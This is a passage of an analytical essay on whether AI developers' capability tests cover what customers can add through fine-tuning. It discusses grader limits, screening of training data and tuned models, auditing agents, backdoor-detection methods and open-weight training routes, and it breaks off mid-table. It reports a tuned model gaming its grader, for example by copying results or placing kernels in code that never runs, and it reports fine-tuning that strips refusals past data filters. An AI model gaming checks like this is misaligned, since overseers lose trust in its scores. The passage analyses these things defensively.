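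It's also unclear how far reinforcement learning creates new abilities. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared it with supervised training on the model's own correct answers to the same problems. One round of supervised training didn't improve on the original model's 29% accuracy. Reinforcement learning did better on every set of problems, because the model learned to reliably solve problems that it had previously solved only occasionally. The paper describes this as sharpening what the model could already do.

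If that is all it does, a developer can anticipate some of the gain by giving the untuned model many attempts. A model that solves a problem on 10% of independent attempts has about a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12, the number of attempts Wallace and colleagues allowed for hacking challenges. If tuning raises the success rate per attempt to 80%, the chance of at least one success in 12 rises only from 72% to nearly 100%. The tuned model would still be more dangerous in a long task where every step has to go right, or in an attack where a failed attempt would alert the victim.

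### When reinforcement fine-tuning fails

Reinforcement fine-tuning can't improve a model that succeeds 0% of the time, as OpenAI warns customers. How low the success rate can be in practice depends on how many answers the service samples per prompt. With 16 answers and a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, so the model learns nothing from most prompts. With 160 answers, the chance is about 80%. A customer can therefore make up for a low success rate by paying for more answers.

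Zi and Hang, who work on fine-tuning at OpenAI, describe an example in their conference talk *Fine Tuning the Enterprise*. Cosine, which makes coding agents, gave its model no credit unless the code it wrote passed the tests. Cosine therefore had to use larger batches and more computing power so that each batch would contain some successes.

A grader that scores near misses above hopeless attempts can also help, because the model can then make progress on a task it has never fully solved. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends a smooth score over pass or fail. Designing such a grader takes expertise, because the customer has to know which partial results lead towards a solution.

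The gain from reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model. Makora tried the same training on open-weight Qwen models with up to 32 billion weights, and their scores soon stopped rising. Tehrani and colleagues think these models could solve only a limited number of the problems. GPT-5 could write kernels well enough to get useful scores from the start. A provider that doesn't offer its strongest models for fine-tuning may therefore prevent some customers from gaining anything from reinforcement learning.

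A model can score well without learning the task. Makora found that its model gamed the grader in six ways. In one, the model called the existing software and then ran a kernel that only copied the result. In another, it wrote a fast kernel but put it in a part of the program that never ran. Makora added a check that the program uses the model's kernel, and used an untuned GPT-5 to look for other tricks. According to Microsoft's documentation, a significant gap between scores on the training prompts and the held-back prompts is a sign of this problem. However, a trick that works on both sets would not produce this gap.

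### Limits on graders and spending

Some of the providers' limits on graders restrict what a model can learn, while others only make training slower or more expensive:

| Limit | What it holds back |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's Python grader has no network access | Checks that need a live system or outside software |
| The same grader gets one processor core, 2 GB of memory and two minutes | Heavy checks, such as large simulations |
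| Microsoft's model graders come from a fixed list | Judgements that those models can't make reliably |
| Google accepts at most 16 weighted reward functions | Almost nothing, because one function can combine many checks |
| Microsoft pauses a job when it reaches $5,000 | Nothing, for a customer willing to pay more |

Microsoft's Python grader has the most restrictive limits. It is confined to one ordinary processor core, so it couldn't time each kernel on an H100, a powerful AI chip, as Makora's grader did. It can still run less demanding checks, and Microsoft provides 16 software libraries for graders, including one for chemistry and one for biology. Customers can also do slow calculations in advance and store the results with the prompts, where the grader can read them. This works if the right answer is known before training, but not if each new answer needs its own experiment.

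A grader that runs on the customer's own server avoids these limits. Google comes close by letting customers score answers with their own web program. The program has to run on Google Cloud's hosting service, but it could presumably pass the work on to other machines. In May 2026, Microsoft offered a similar grader only in a private preview.

OpenAI went further with what Zi and Hang call Agent RFT, a version of reinforcement fine-tuning in which the model can use the customer's tools while it trains. The tools and the grader both ran on the customer's servers. Zi and Hang say this was the first time OpenAI had let its models interact with the outside world during training. Using tools during training matters for capability because the model can practise on the customer's actual systems instead of only answering questions about them.

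Microsoft originally offered GPT-4o and o3-mini as model graders. In April 2026, it added GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions (Microsoft, 2026). A customer whose task is too hard for these models to judge needs a grader based on code or on known answers.

A customer can do a lot of training before the $5,000 pause. At OpenAI's launch price of $100 an hour, according to VentureBeat, $5,000 would pay for up to 50 hours, or fewer if the customer also pays for a model to do the grading. A customer who resumes the job faces no further spending limit. The pause might deter a hobbyist or alert a company to a mistake, but it wouldn't stop a well-funded group.

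The limit on the number of prompts matters even less. In July 2025, Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)* listed a maximum of 50,000 examples per file, far above the few hundred that Google describes as typical.

### Gains published by sellers

Most of the results from reinforcement fine-tuning services come from companies with something to sell. OpenAI sold the service, and its customers sell products built on the tuned models. These are the main published gains from 2025 and 2026, all of them from sellers:

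| Company | Task | Reported gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makora | Writing correct GPU kernels with GPT-5 | 43.7% to 77.0% | Tehrani and colleagues |
| OpenAI's own example | Answering questions from 2,800 financial reports | 0.53 to 0.65 | Zi and Hang |
| Cognition | Choosing which files in a codebase to edit | About 10 points | Zi and Hang |
| Ambience | Assigning medical billing codes | 5 points | Zi and Hang |
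| Rogo | Supporting financial answers with evidence | 21% | Zi and Hang |
| SafetyKit | Moderating content | 86% to 90% | VentureBeat |
| Accordance | Analysing tax questions | 39% | VentureBeat |
| Milo | Handling complex scheduling | 25 points | VentureBeat |

Only three of the eight rows give a starting score. Accordance's row has none, so readers can't tell whether its accuracy rose by 39 percentage points or by 39% of its starting score. Sellers also have little reason to publish the jobs that failed.

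Makora's result is the best documented. The test had 264 problems, and Tehrani and colleagues removed close matches to them from the training data. The tuned model's score rose to 83.7% when it had three attempts instead of one. A larger system that Makora built for the task solved up to 97.4% of problems and was faster than the compiler on 72.9%. In their talk, Zi and Hang say Makora beat the state of the art by "about 72%", which sounds like a much larger claim but may be a garbled version of the 72.9% figure.

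Several of these gains needed little data. According to Zi and Hang, Makora used about 100 prompts, and Cognition gained about 5 points from 100 examples and 10 from 1,000. A customer with a good grader may therefore not need a large dataset.

### Gains measured by other researchers

The strongest academic evidence comes from *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* by Wen, Si and colleagues (2025). They used supervised fine-tuning to teach GPT-4.1 to predict which of two AI research ideas would do better in experiments, training it on 6,000 pairs from earlier papers, labelled with the winner. On 1,585 newer pairs, its accuracy rose from 51.9% to 77%. OpenAI's o3, a stronger reasoning model, did no better than chance without tuning, even with the same software for finding relevant papers.

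The researchers asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and marked the model wrong if its answers conflicted. Some of the gain may therefore come from greater consistency. In the comparison with human experts, the system got 29 of 45 pairs right and the experts' majority vote got 22, but that sample is small. Still, a customer's tuned model clearly did better at this task than a more capable untuned one from the same developer.

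The same data helped a weaker model much less, raising GPT-3.5 Turbo from 45.0% to 53.7%. Training GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning didn't help, even though the researchers kept only the reasoning that led to correct predictions. Wen and colleagues suspect that a model performing near chance often reaches the right answer for bad reasons. OpenAI similarly warns that reinforcement fine-tuning can reward bad reasoning when the model makes a lucky guess.

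The one result from cybersecurity is far weaker. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) tests whether a model can investigate a cyberattack by searching a company's security logs. Supervised training through Microsoft's service on records of 253 investigations raised GPT-4o's average score only from 0.293 to 0.298. The model improved on four of the eight incidents and got worse on the other four. The task is defensive, but it requires many of the same skills as hacking, such as writing queries and following a trail over many steps.

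Medical studies report much larger gains on narrower tasks. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients’ Message Classifications*, tuning GPT-4o raised its accuracy from 54% to 96% at telling whether a patient's message belonged in one category or several. Tuning also raised its accuracy at recognising urgent messages from 90% to 97.5%. *Leveraging large language models for rare disease named entity recognition* describes a smaller gain for GPT-4o mini at finding the names of rare diseases in text. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed names and false ones, the tuned model scored 0.837, against 0.776 for the untuned model with examples in its prompt.

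*Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* reports the largest change. Fine-tuning raised the share of diagnoses that GPT-4o mini matched with the exact billing code from under 4% to between 85% and 96%, depending on the test. However, the researchers built those tests themselves and didn't report how the tuned model did on full clinical notes. A Llama model with one billion weights did slightly better than GPT-4o mini on all five tests after the same kind of training. The gain seems to have come almost entirely from the data, since neither model could reliably produce the codes beforehand.

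Customers have been able to make useful gains in chemistry since GPT-3. According to *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, researchers fine-tuned that model on small sets of experimental results, and it matched or beat specialised prediction software on various tasks. One was predicting how metals would mix in an alloy, which is close to the coatings example.

In *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?*, Jesson tested OpenAI's service on three tasks for TensorZero, a company that makes tools for AI developers. Reinforcement fine-tuning made o4-mini better at extracting names from text and working at a computer's command line, but worse at customer service. The command-line training used only two recorded conversations and cost about $169. Supervised training on the same conversations cost 70 cents and made a different model, GPT-4.1 mini, worse.

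These studies show that customers can make large gains on narrow tasks with clear answers, and sometimes on programming tasks where a computer can check the result. None of them measures what customers could add to a model's ability to help with biological weapons or break into computer systems. The cybersecurity study suggests that a few hundred examples of a complex task may teach a model very little, but it used an old model and no grader.

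### Buying data and hiring experts

The usual reply is that developers can commission experts to write training data, license private archives or pay for experiments. OpenAI did some of this for gpt-oss, using material on laboratory skills created with Gryphon Scientific.

Two of the largest gains above support this reply. Wen and colleagues took their data from published papers, and Makora took its prompts from public code. OpenAI could have collected the same material, so neither case contradicts premise 2. They are a bigger problem for premise 3, which requires the developer's own test to come close to the best possible result, because OpenAI would have had to think of building those datasets for those tasks before releasing the models.

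A developer can also learn from its customers. OpenAI offered a 50% discount on reinforcement fine-tuning to organisations that shared their training data, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI could use this data to repeat its own tests, but customers with a valuable archive or something to hide have the most reason not to share it. Customers can also keep their grading methods private by running the grader on their own servers, which Zi and Hang suggest for those with very sensitive data.

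A developer can buy some kinds of data much faster than others. Within weeks, experts can write questions, correct a model's answers and explain common mistakes. But they can't recreate the records of forty years of failed batches from memory, and repeating the experiments would take far longer than the 14 business days that OpenAI allowed for changes to the gpt-oss tests. The developer also has to guess which archives matter. Each customer needs good data for only one task, but the developer would need to match the best-placed customer on every relevant task.

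OpenAI advises customers to look for tasks on which human experts consistently agree but the best models struggle, which conflicts with premise 2. In The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1*, an OpenAI researcher calls the method especially valuable for startups that train agents on rare data. Since OpenAI sells fine-tuning on this basis, it can't reasonably assume that its customers have nothing to add.

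The reply is more convincing for dangerous capabilities than for commercial ones, because the developer has only a few dangerous subjects to cover and can spend heavily on each. People who hold rare and dangerous records may already know how to use them, so a tuned model might add little to what they can do. Their existing expertise is less reassuring if someone steals the records, or if a skilled group wants to do in a month what would otherwise take years. Premise 2 is probably true of an amateur working from public sources, but it's false for customers in general.

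## What screening of data and tuned models stops

Providers check customers, training files and finished models, so a customer with dangerous training material that the developer lacked may still be unable to use it. Premise 4 assumes that these checks keep dangerous material out. OpenAI and Microsoft publish the kinds of harm they check for, but usually not the threshold at which a file or model fails.

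### The checks, from sign-up to use

| Stage | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Only recent users of fine-tuning | An Azure cloud subscription, and a role that allows deployment |
| Training file | Fails if too many examples break usage policy | Fails if content in any of four categories exceeds a set severity |
| Tuned model | Has to pass a threshold in each of 13 categories | Has to keep harmful answers below a set rate in the same four categories |
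| Use | Repeated high-risk requests bring an error and a warning, then loss of access | Filters act on prompts and answers, by default from medium severity |

Microsoft's service checks customers only lightly. A subscription is free to create. Ordinary users in an organisation can train a model, but only "Owners" can deploy it. Because the organisation chooses its own owners, this rule helps it control its staff but does not protect the public from the organisation itself.

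Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* covers four categories of harmful content: violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate and fairness. Microsoft scans the training file before the job starts. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the new model and counts the harmful answers. Customers can't change the thresholds for either check. If the data or the model fails, Microsoft names the categories responsible, doesn't charge for the training, and invites the customer to fix the data and resubmit.

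OpenAI has screened training files since it opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023. At that time, it used its public moderation classifier and a second system based on GPT-4. It now also tests each supervised fine-tuned model. OpenAI lists 13 categories for this test, including hate, threats, propaganda, sexual content, self-harm instructions, sensitive data and advice on illicit acts. If too many answers fail in any one category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which one.

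The last check happens while people use the model. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly makes high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access to the model if it continues, usually for more than seven days. OpenAI says it may also block individual users over suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. This is the only check in the table that OpenAI or Microsoft describes as aimed at dangerous science. But OpenAI describes it for GPT-5, which is newer than any model customers can train on OpenAI's own service. For tuned versions of GPT-4o, OpenAI said in 2024 only that it monitored usage and continuously ran automated safety tests.

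### Prohibited content and useful content

Nearly all checks on fine-tuning data and tuned models look for content that breaks a usage policy, but a customer can make a model more capable with data that breaks no policy.

Microsoft introduced its scan of training files and its test of finished models in *Announcing Fine Tuning for GPT-4, AI Studio Support, and API improvements* (AliciaFrame, 2024). The same post quotes an engineer at NI, which makes test and measurement systems. NI had fine-tuned GPT-4 on LabVIEW, its graphical programming language, which the model's original training data hadn't covered. On NI's internal measures, the tuned model did at least twice as well as the best alternative the company had tried. That figure comes from a customer quoted in a sales announcement, but even a much smaller gain would show that fine-tuning can add a capability. The job was legitimate, and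 LabVIEW code contains no violence or hate for Microsoft's checks to flag. The checks would also have nothing to flag if a customer used equally inoffensive data to teach the model a dangerous technical skill.

The category closest to dangerous capability is OpenAI's "illicit", which covers advice on committing illicit acts such as shoplifting. A test in this category shows whether the tuned model will give such advice, but not whether the advice is better than the original model could have given.

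In reinforcement fine-tuning, the training file may contain only questions, without answers, which leaves less to screen. Tests after training therefore matter more for this method.

### Openly harmful data

In 2023, filters did badly even on files full of harmful requests and answers, where they should do best. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes the $0.20 experiment with ten examples that underlies the Stanford brief. In tests on 330 harmful instructions across 11 kinds of prohibited use, GPT-3.5 Turbo complied fully with 1.8% before training and 88.8% after.

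OpenAI was already screening training files, but this didn't stop the fine-tuning job. The researchers ran 100 harmful examples through OpenAI's public classifier, which flagged 21% of the answers. GPT-4, given a written policy and asked to judge the same examples, gave all 100 its highest rating for harm. A much better filter was therefore possible with the models of the time.

The result reflects the model's willingness to help, not its ability. The rate was 87.0% with 50 examples and 91.8% with 100, hardly different from the result with ten. If the examples had been teaching the model new skills, ten times as many should have made a bigger difference.

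Providers have added several protections since then. Microsoft's two checks date from May 2024, and OpenAI's continuing tests of tuned models from August 2024 at the latest. OpenAI added its checks for hazardous information with GPT-5. Qi and colleagues also tried a defence that a provider could use without rejecting any customers. Mixing 100 examples of proper refusals into the 100 harmful examples cut the rate of full compliance from 91.8% to 23.0%. This helps preserve refusals, but it wouldn't remove any technical knowledge that a customer's data had added.

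The public classifier has also changed. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports its accuracy on a scale where a score near 1 means it finds most of the harmful text and flags little else. The classifier scores 0.950 for sexual content, 0.747 for illicit advice and 0.637 for threatening harassment. These scores partly depend on how common each kind of content is in the test data, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, the classifier seems much better at recognising sexual content than illicit advice. Its 13 categories differ slightly from those in the test of tuned models, and none covers biology, chemistry or hacking as a subject.

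A data filter probably stops many careless attempts that use openly harmful files, but researchers have found data that passes item-by-item checks and still teaches prohibited behaviour.

### Ordinary data

A customer can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a popular public set of everyday instructions and answers, and full compliance with harmful requests rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. With Dolly, a similar set, it rose from 4.5% to 23.9%. Such data contains nothing for a training-file filter to catch, so only a test of the finished model can reveal the problem.

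Safety tests of tuned models can be unreliable. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained small open-weight models on the same two datasets and measured how often they complied with 440 unsafe instructions. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, which sets chance details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the model from one run complied with 73% of the instructions and the model from another with 82%. Scores also changed when the researchers retested the same model, because a model's answers vary.

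This variation can decide whether a model near the threshold passes. Suppose a provider asks 100 questions in a category and blocks any model that gives more than ten harmful answers. A model that gives harmful answers 8% of the time on average should pass, but it will fail about 18% of such tests by chance. With 13 categories, an honest customer's model could fail this way in any of them.

Fraser and colleagues also trained a model on its own answers to the same questions, which did much less damage to its refusals. New material seems to cause most of the damage, and it is the usual reason to fine-tune a model.

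These accidental changes matter little for the upper-bound claim if the developer has tested a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Ordinary data can still make a model more capable, as in the LabVIEW case, but usually in a harmless field.

### Scientific data that someone could misuse

Suppose a vaccine company uploads thousands of records of its attempts to grow a weakened virus. The records are lawful, accurate and inoffensive. A model trained on them might help the company make vaccines faster, but also help someone else grow a more dangerous virus.

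A filter could detect that the file is about virology and contains detailed laboratory methods, and it might pick out the names of dangerous organisms. But it couldn't determine from the text why the customer wants the model, who will use it, or whether the original model already contained the same information. And if the value of the records lies in a pattern across thousands of them, as in the coatings archive, a filter that checks one record at a time may flag none of them.

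Blocking everything about virology would turn away vaccine companies, hospitals and universities, so the provider would do better to judge a file by both its content and what the provider knows about the customer. It might accept a file of virus records from a verified vaccine company but send the same file from an unknown account to a human reviewer. OpenAI already has a special access programme for life-science organisations that need less restricted versions of its services. It describes the programme as a way to use its models, not to train them, but the same identity checks could serve both purposes.

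Premise 4 is therefore plausible for openly criminal instructions but weak for legitimate scientific records. The records are also more likely than the instructions to contain something the model doesn't already know.

### What false alarms cost customers

Providers can't simply make the filters much stricter, because honest customers already complain about them. These complaints come from public forums, where people mostly post when something has gone wrong, so they show that problems can occur but not how often.

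In *Fine-tuning flagged Moderation Policy customization*, a customer working in health care describes training a model on scientific papers. OpenAI's fine-tuning service flagged several lines of the training file, some apparently because they contained names or search results. The public classifier passed the same lines. In *Model Tuning API restricts content with no appeal*, a customer tried to build a therapy assistant but couldn't get the training data approved, although ChatGPT answered the same prompts.

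Screening can block the training of classifiers, since a model that recognises violent text needs examples of it. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, reports that Microsoft rejected an organisation's training data for a classifier because the data contained violence. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to modify the content filters on its deployed models, but that approval didn't cover training.

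The academic researcher who started the discussion *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* was trying to train GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse. OpenAI blocked the training file without saying which lines caused the problem, and blocked a public benchmark of political posts from Twitter in the same way. Its support team suggested removing problematic examples, but then the researcher could not have compared the results with earlier ones. Another customer in the discussion removed the 17 of 900 examples flagged by the public classifier, and OpenAI still rejected the rest.

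The checks also change over time and between models. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer reports that OpenAI accepted a dataset for GPT-3.5 but called the same file unsafe for GPT-4.1 mini and other newer models. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer trained GPT-4.1 mini to plan the steps of a data analysis, and the model passed OpenAI's safety tests. When the customer later repeated the job with the same data, settings and random seed, the new model failed. A reply in the discussion said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from recurring, which suggests that the problem was in the test rather than the data.

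A business that depends on fine-tuning can't plan reliably if the provider's screening may reverse an earlier decision. Such customers also give the provider a commercial reason to loosen its filters, so a provider whose safety case relies on screening would need to specify who may loosen them and on what evidence.

### An auditor that reads the data and questions the model

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes a language model agent that checks a fine-tuning job as a human investigator would, by reading the training file, guessing what it teaches, and testing the finished model for that. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, can question both the original model and the fine-tuned one. It can also run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, or adapt that test to something it noticed in the data. It then gives the job a risk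 score from 0 to 10.

Egler and colleagues used OpenAI's service to train eight models for harmful purposes and five for harmless ones. OpenAI's public classifier flagged nothing in most of the eight harmful datasets. The agent audited each model 20 times, with these results when the researchers set the threshold to allow 1% false alarms:

| What the agent could do | Harmful jobs detected |
|---|---|
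| Question both models | 1.4% |
| Run the standard test | 19.4% |
| Read the dataset | 23.1% |
| Read the dataset, question the models and adapt the test | 47.7% |
| All of these, plus get summaries of the dataset and run code | 56.2% |

The table shows why separate checks on the file and the model miss so much. An agent that can examine both uses the data to decide what to ask the model, then uses the model's answers to test its suspicions. The agent caught each of the eight harmful models in at least one audit.

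The false-alarm rate is much less certain than it looks, because it comes from only 100 audits of five harmless models, so 1% is a single audit. When no false alarms were allowed, detection with the full set of tools fell from 56.2% to 6.2%, but the agent with fewer tools, in the fourth row, still detected 45.3%.

The auditing agent gave high risk scores to one of the harmless datasets, a set of questions about the role of proteins in disease, because it assessed the data as teaching false medical information. This concern is different from misuse, but the error shows that a capable auditor can still misjudge harmless biology data.

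Even a true false-alarm rate of 1% would be too high for automatic blocking. If ten of 10,000 jobs were malicious, the agent would catch five or six of them but also flag about 100 honest jobs, so around 95% of its alarms would be false. It would be more useful for choosing which jobs a human should review. The simplest version is also affordable. An audit using only the dataset and questions to the models cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the training job itself.

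Repeating the audit also improves detection. Egler and colleagues gave a second agent the results of ten earlier audits and let it investigate further. When the agents had access to only the dataset and the models, this method detected 49.4% of harmful jobs with no false alarms, up from 5.6% for a single agent with the same access.

The provider's response to an alarm matters as much as the detection rate. An attacker who can submit three different jobs, each with an independent 56.2% chance of detection, has about an 82% chance of getting at least one through. If the first detection closes the account, that chance falls to 44%. Inviting customers to correct their data and try again is fair to the honest majority, but a provider would need to respond more strictly to signs of deliberate deception.

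### Later ways to find out what a model learned

Several newer methods look for hidden behaviour, which a model shows only under certain conditions and ordinary tests may therefore miss. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which the provider adds a small adapter that makes a tuned model describe what it has learned. The researchers implanted known behaviours in hundreds of models, then trained one adapter to make all of them report their own. On nine models covertly trained to comply with harmful requests, the method identified the behaviour in 57.8% of attempts, and at least once for seven of the nine. An attempt counted as a success if any of five guesses was right, which is easier than deciding whether to block a fine-tuning job.

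Such reports can also be wrong. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) built a version of the adapter that uses the tuned model's own training data. It detected all seven behaviours they had implanted and gave about half as many false reports as the earlier method. Seven is a small sample, but the approach suits a fine-tuning service well because the provider always has the customer's training file.

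Other researchers look inside the model for signs of harmful training that don't show in its answers. *CANARY* (2026) compares the model's internal activity before and after training, using a tool that separates the activity into more meaningful parts. It assumes that harmful training changes this activity before it affects what the model writes.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tried to find hidden behaviour from the changed weights alone. A script produced a one-page summary of the words the changes affected most, and a language model compared it with a short description of the training's intended purpose. Among small models trained with full fine-tuning, this method caught 40 of the 47 with hidden behaviour and wrongly flagged 7 of the 320 clean ones (2.2%). Among models trained with adapters, it caught none of the 48 with hidden behaviour.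 Since fine-tuning services usually train adapters, the method would fail on the models they usually produce. When the language model was instead given a comparison of the original and tuned models' outputs, it caught 41 of those 48.

Bulut's use of a description of the intended change is a good idea, and a provider could combine it with any of these methods. A customer would state the purpose of a job, and the auditor would look for anything else the model had learned. This would spare many honest customers from false alarms, but only if the provider has some reason to trust the description. When Bulut's description said that the suspicious change was intended, the reviewer flagged only one of the 47 models.

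Two other recent methods need less knowledge of what to look for. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains a suspect model a little further on a small fixed dataset, which can expose hidden behaviour even when the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. The method has worked in controlled settings so far, but it still needs to be compared with other auditing methods. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares the answers of the original and tuned models across a list of tasks. It can find biased content only in the listed tasks, and it sometimes flags words that the model learned in legitimate training.

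### Testing tuned models for ability

All these auditing methods look for behaviour that a provider would want to forbid. A customer who openly trains a model on virology records may have nothing to hide, and the model may refuse every harmful request in the test. An honest description of the job would match what the model learned. The job could therefore pass the audit even if training had raised the model's capabilities above the level the developer measured.

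The provider could check for this directly by running the developer's pre-release dangerous-capability tests on the tuned model. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft lists such a test among its checks on tuned models. Running the full set on every job would be expensive, but most jobs have nothing to do with biology, chemistry or hacking. The provider could use a filter to identify each file's subject and decide which models need the test, even if the filter can't determine the customer's intentions.

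The results would need careful interpretation, because a tuned model might refuse the questions, or answer them badly if it was trained to reply in an unusual format. An auditing agent could reduce the format problem by reading the training file and asking its questions in the same style. The provider should also compare the tuned model with the original, not just with the customer's previous version, because a customer can spread a large gain over several small tuning jobs.

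## Gains reached outside the restricted service

When a provider rejects a training file or blocks a tuned model, the customer still has several ways to get the same ability outside the service. Premise 5 assumes there are none. The effect on the upper-bound claim depends on which model becomes more capable.

If a customer pays for freer access to a closed model, the model may exceed the capability level its developer measured, which would make the claim about that model false. If the customer trains an open-weight model instead, the closed model is unchanged and the claim about it can still be true, but the claim is no longer an upper bound on what the customer can do.

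| Route | What becomes more capable | Does the developer's test cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated access to a closed model | The closed model | Only if the test allowed for the wider options |
| Training an open-weight model | A different model | No |
| Distilling a closed model | A different model | No |
| Adding tools and agent software | The closed model together with the software | Only if the test used software as good as the customer's |

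### Paying for wider access to a closed model

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells a product called Nova Forge that gives customers much deeper access to Amazon's Nova models than an ordinary fine-tuning service allows. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) announced its general release on 2 December 2025. SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025) reports that AWS told CNBC it would cost $100,000 a year.

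| | Ordinary fine-tuning services | Nova Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The finished model, or the customer's tuned version | Also earlier checkpoints, from before the model was finished |
| Data | The customer's examples | Also large amounts of plain text, mixed with data Amazon selected for Nova |
| Grader | Code on the provider's machines or, at Google, a web program | The customer's own systems, including simulators |
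| Safeguards | Set by the provider | Customers can add their own, using Amazon's toolkit |

The biggest change is access to earlier checkpoints. A model first learns to predict text, which is called pre-training, and later learns to answer questions and decline some of them. AWS recommends that customers with a lot of text start from the pre-trained checkpoint, because the model learns a new subject best at that stage. Customers with less text can start from a later checkpoint and use a lower learning rate. Starting from the pre-trained checkpoint avoids the later training that may have kept the Gemini models from learning new facts in Wu and colleagues' experiment.

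AWS also claims that training on a mix of Amazon's and the customer's data does much less damage to a model's other abilities than training on the customer's data alone. A customer of an ordinary service can only imitate this mix by collecting the model's own answers to general questions.

Forge also removes most of the limits on graders. If scoring an answer takes more than 15 minutes, or the task involves a long exchange, the customer can run the whole process with its own software, according to AWS's *Reinforcement Learning*. Microsoft's Python grader, by comparison, has to finish within two minutes. AWS gives detailed documentation only to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check which limits remain.

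Two customers report gains on technical work. GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer, trained Nova 2 Lite on its private code. The tuned model beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20 percentage points at producing equivalent function calls and by 16 points at writing new code. Nimbus Therapeutics, a drug developer, says its tuned Nova 2 Lite did 20% to 50% better than Claude Sonnet 4 at predicting molecular properties. Both results come from testimonials on Amazon's sales page. They compare the tuned model with another company's older models rather than with untuned Nova, so they don't show how much the training added or how much of that required Forge.

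Even so, Amazon would have to base any upper-bound claim for Nova on the limits that apply to its least restricted customers, not those of an ordinary fine-tuning service. The same applies to any developer whose sales staff can negotiate special terms with large clients. Amazon does keep some control after training. The custom model runs only in the customer's AWS account, and Info-Tech Research Group, a consultancy, found that AWS's documentation describes no way to export the weights. Amazon also knows who its subscribers are, and the price of $100,000 a year would put off most amateurs.

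### Services that train open-weight models

A customer who trains an open-weight model can change almost everything that a closed model's provider fixes. Until recently, this required a team able to run many graphics chips. Several companies now run the chips for a fee, so customers who lose access when OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service can easily switch to open-weight training. They can reuse their training files and often their graders.

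Thinking Machines Lab sells one such service, called Tinker. The customer writes the training program and sends instructions to Tinker's machines through four functions. These generate an answer from the model, calculate how the weights should change, make the change, and save the result. The customer therefore chooses the loss, the rewards and the order of training. According to the company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026), the service started with 14 Qwen and Llama models and has since added more than 20 others, including Kimi, DeepSeek and gpt-oss. The largest has a trillion weights.

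The company cites self-distillation fine-tuning, developed by researchers at MIT, as an example of what customers can gain from being free to change the training method. In this method, expert demonstrations guide a model as it learns from its own answers. A small Qwen model used tools correctly 42.9% of the time before training, 63.2% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning and 70.6% after the MIT method. Closed services don't offer this method, and a customer who can set only epochs, batch size and learning rate couldn't run it directly, though changing the training data might provide part of the benefit. The 7.4-point gain over supervised fine-tuning is one result on one small model.

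Fireworks AI goes further by letting customers change every weight during reinforcement learning. In April 2026, this was available only to selected customers in a private preview. Fireworks's example code trains Kimi K2.5 and sets the learning rate and the optimiser's parameters directly. Fireworks recommends starting with an adapter and moving to full training once the adapter stops improving. Amazon offers a similar choice for open-weight models. AWS's *Model customization* describes training sessions in which customers write their own training loop and choose between an adapter and full fine-tuning.

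All three companies advertise customers whose tuned models do well. Amazon cites Exowatt, an energy company that trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on 86,000 examples of energy-market analysis. The tuned model beat two Claude models on 2,000 test answers. The task is narrow, but the model is small enough to be cheap to train.

A company that trains open-weight models on customers' data could screen that data as OpenAI does. But it would have less power to stop customers it rejected, because they could download the same weights and train them on ordinary rented computers, and nobody could withdraw the model afterwards.

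### How Thomson Reuters trained its own legal model

The best-documented recent case comes from Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information. The company began with commercial models and fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning, according to *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026). The models got better at the tasks they were trained for but worse at others. The company then began training open-weight models much more deeply.

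*Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, describes a model of the same name. Thomson Reuters started with Qwen3.5-397B, a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and updated all of its weights in several stages. The company first changed the values the model expressed. The model's score on a test of political neutrality rose from 51.5% before Thomson Reuters' training to 97.3% after the last stage. Next, the company continued the model's pre-training on news, contracts, court decisions and practitioners' guides. Finally, it used preference training and reinforcement learning to improve the model's answers and teach it to carry out legal research with tools.

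Lorica puts Thomson Reuters' continued pre-training at 200 billion tokens, including general material to protect the model's other abilities. That is roughly 800 times the largest training file Google's service accepts, which holds about 250 million tokens. Thomson Reuters also trained without an adapter, which would have limited how much the model could absorb. Customers of a closed model cannot train it this way through an ordinary fine-tuning service.

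| Test | Qwen3.5 before training | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 |
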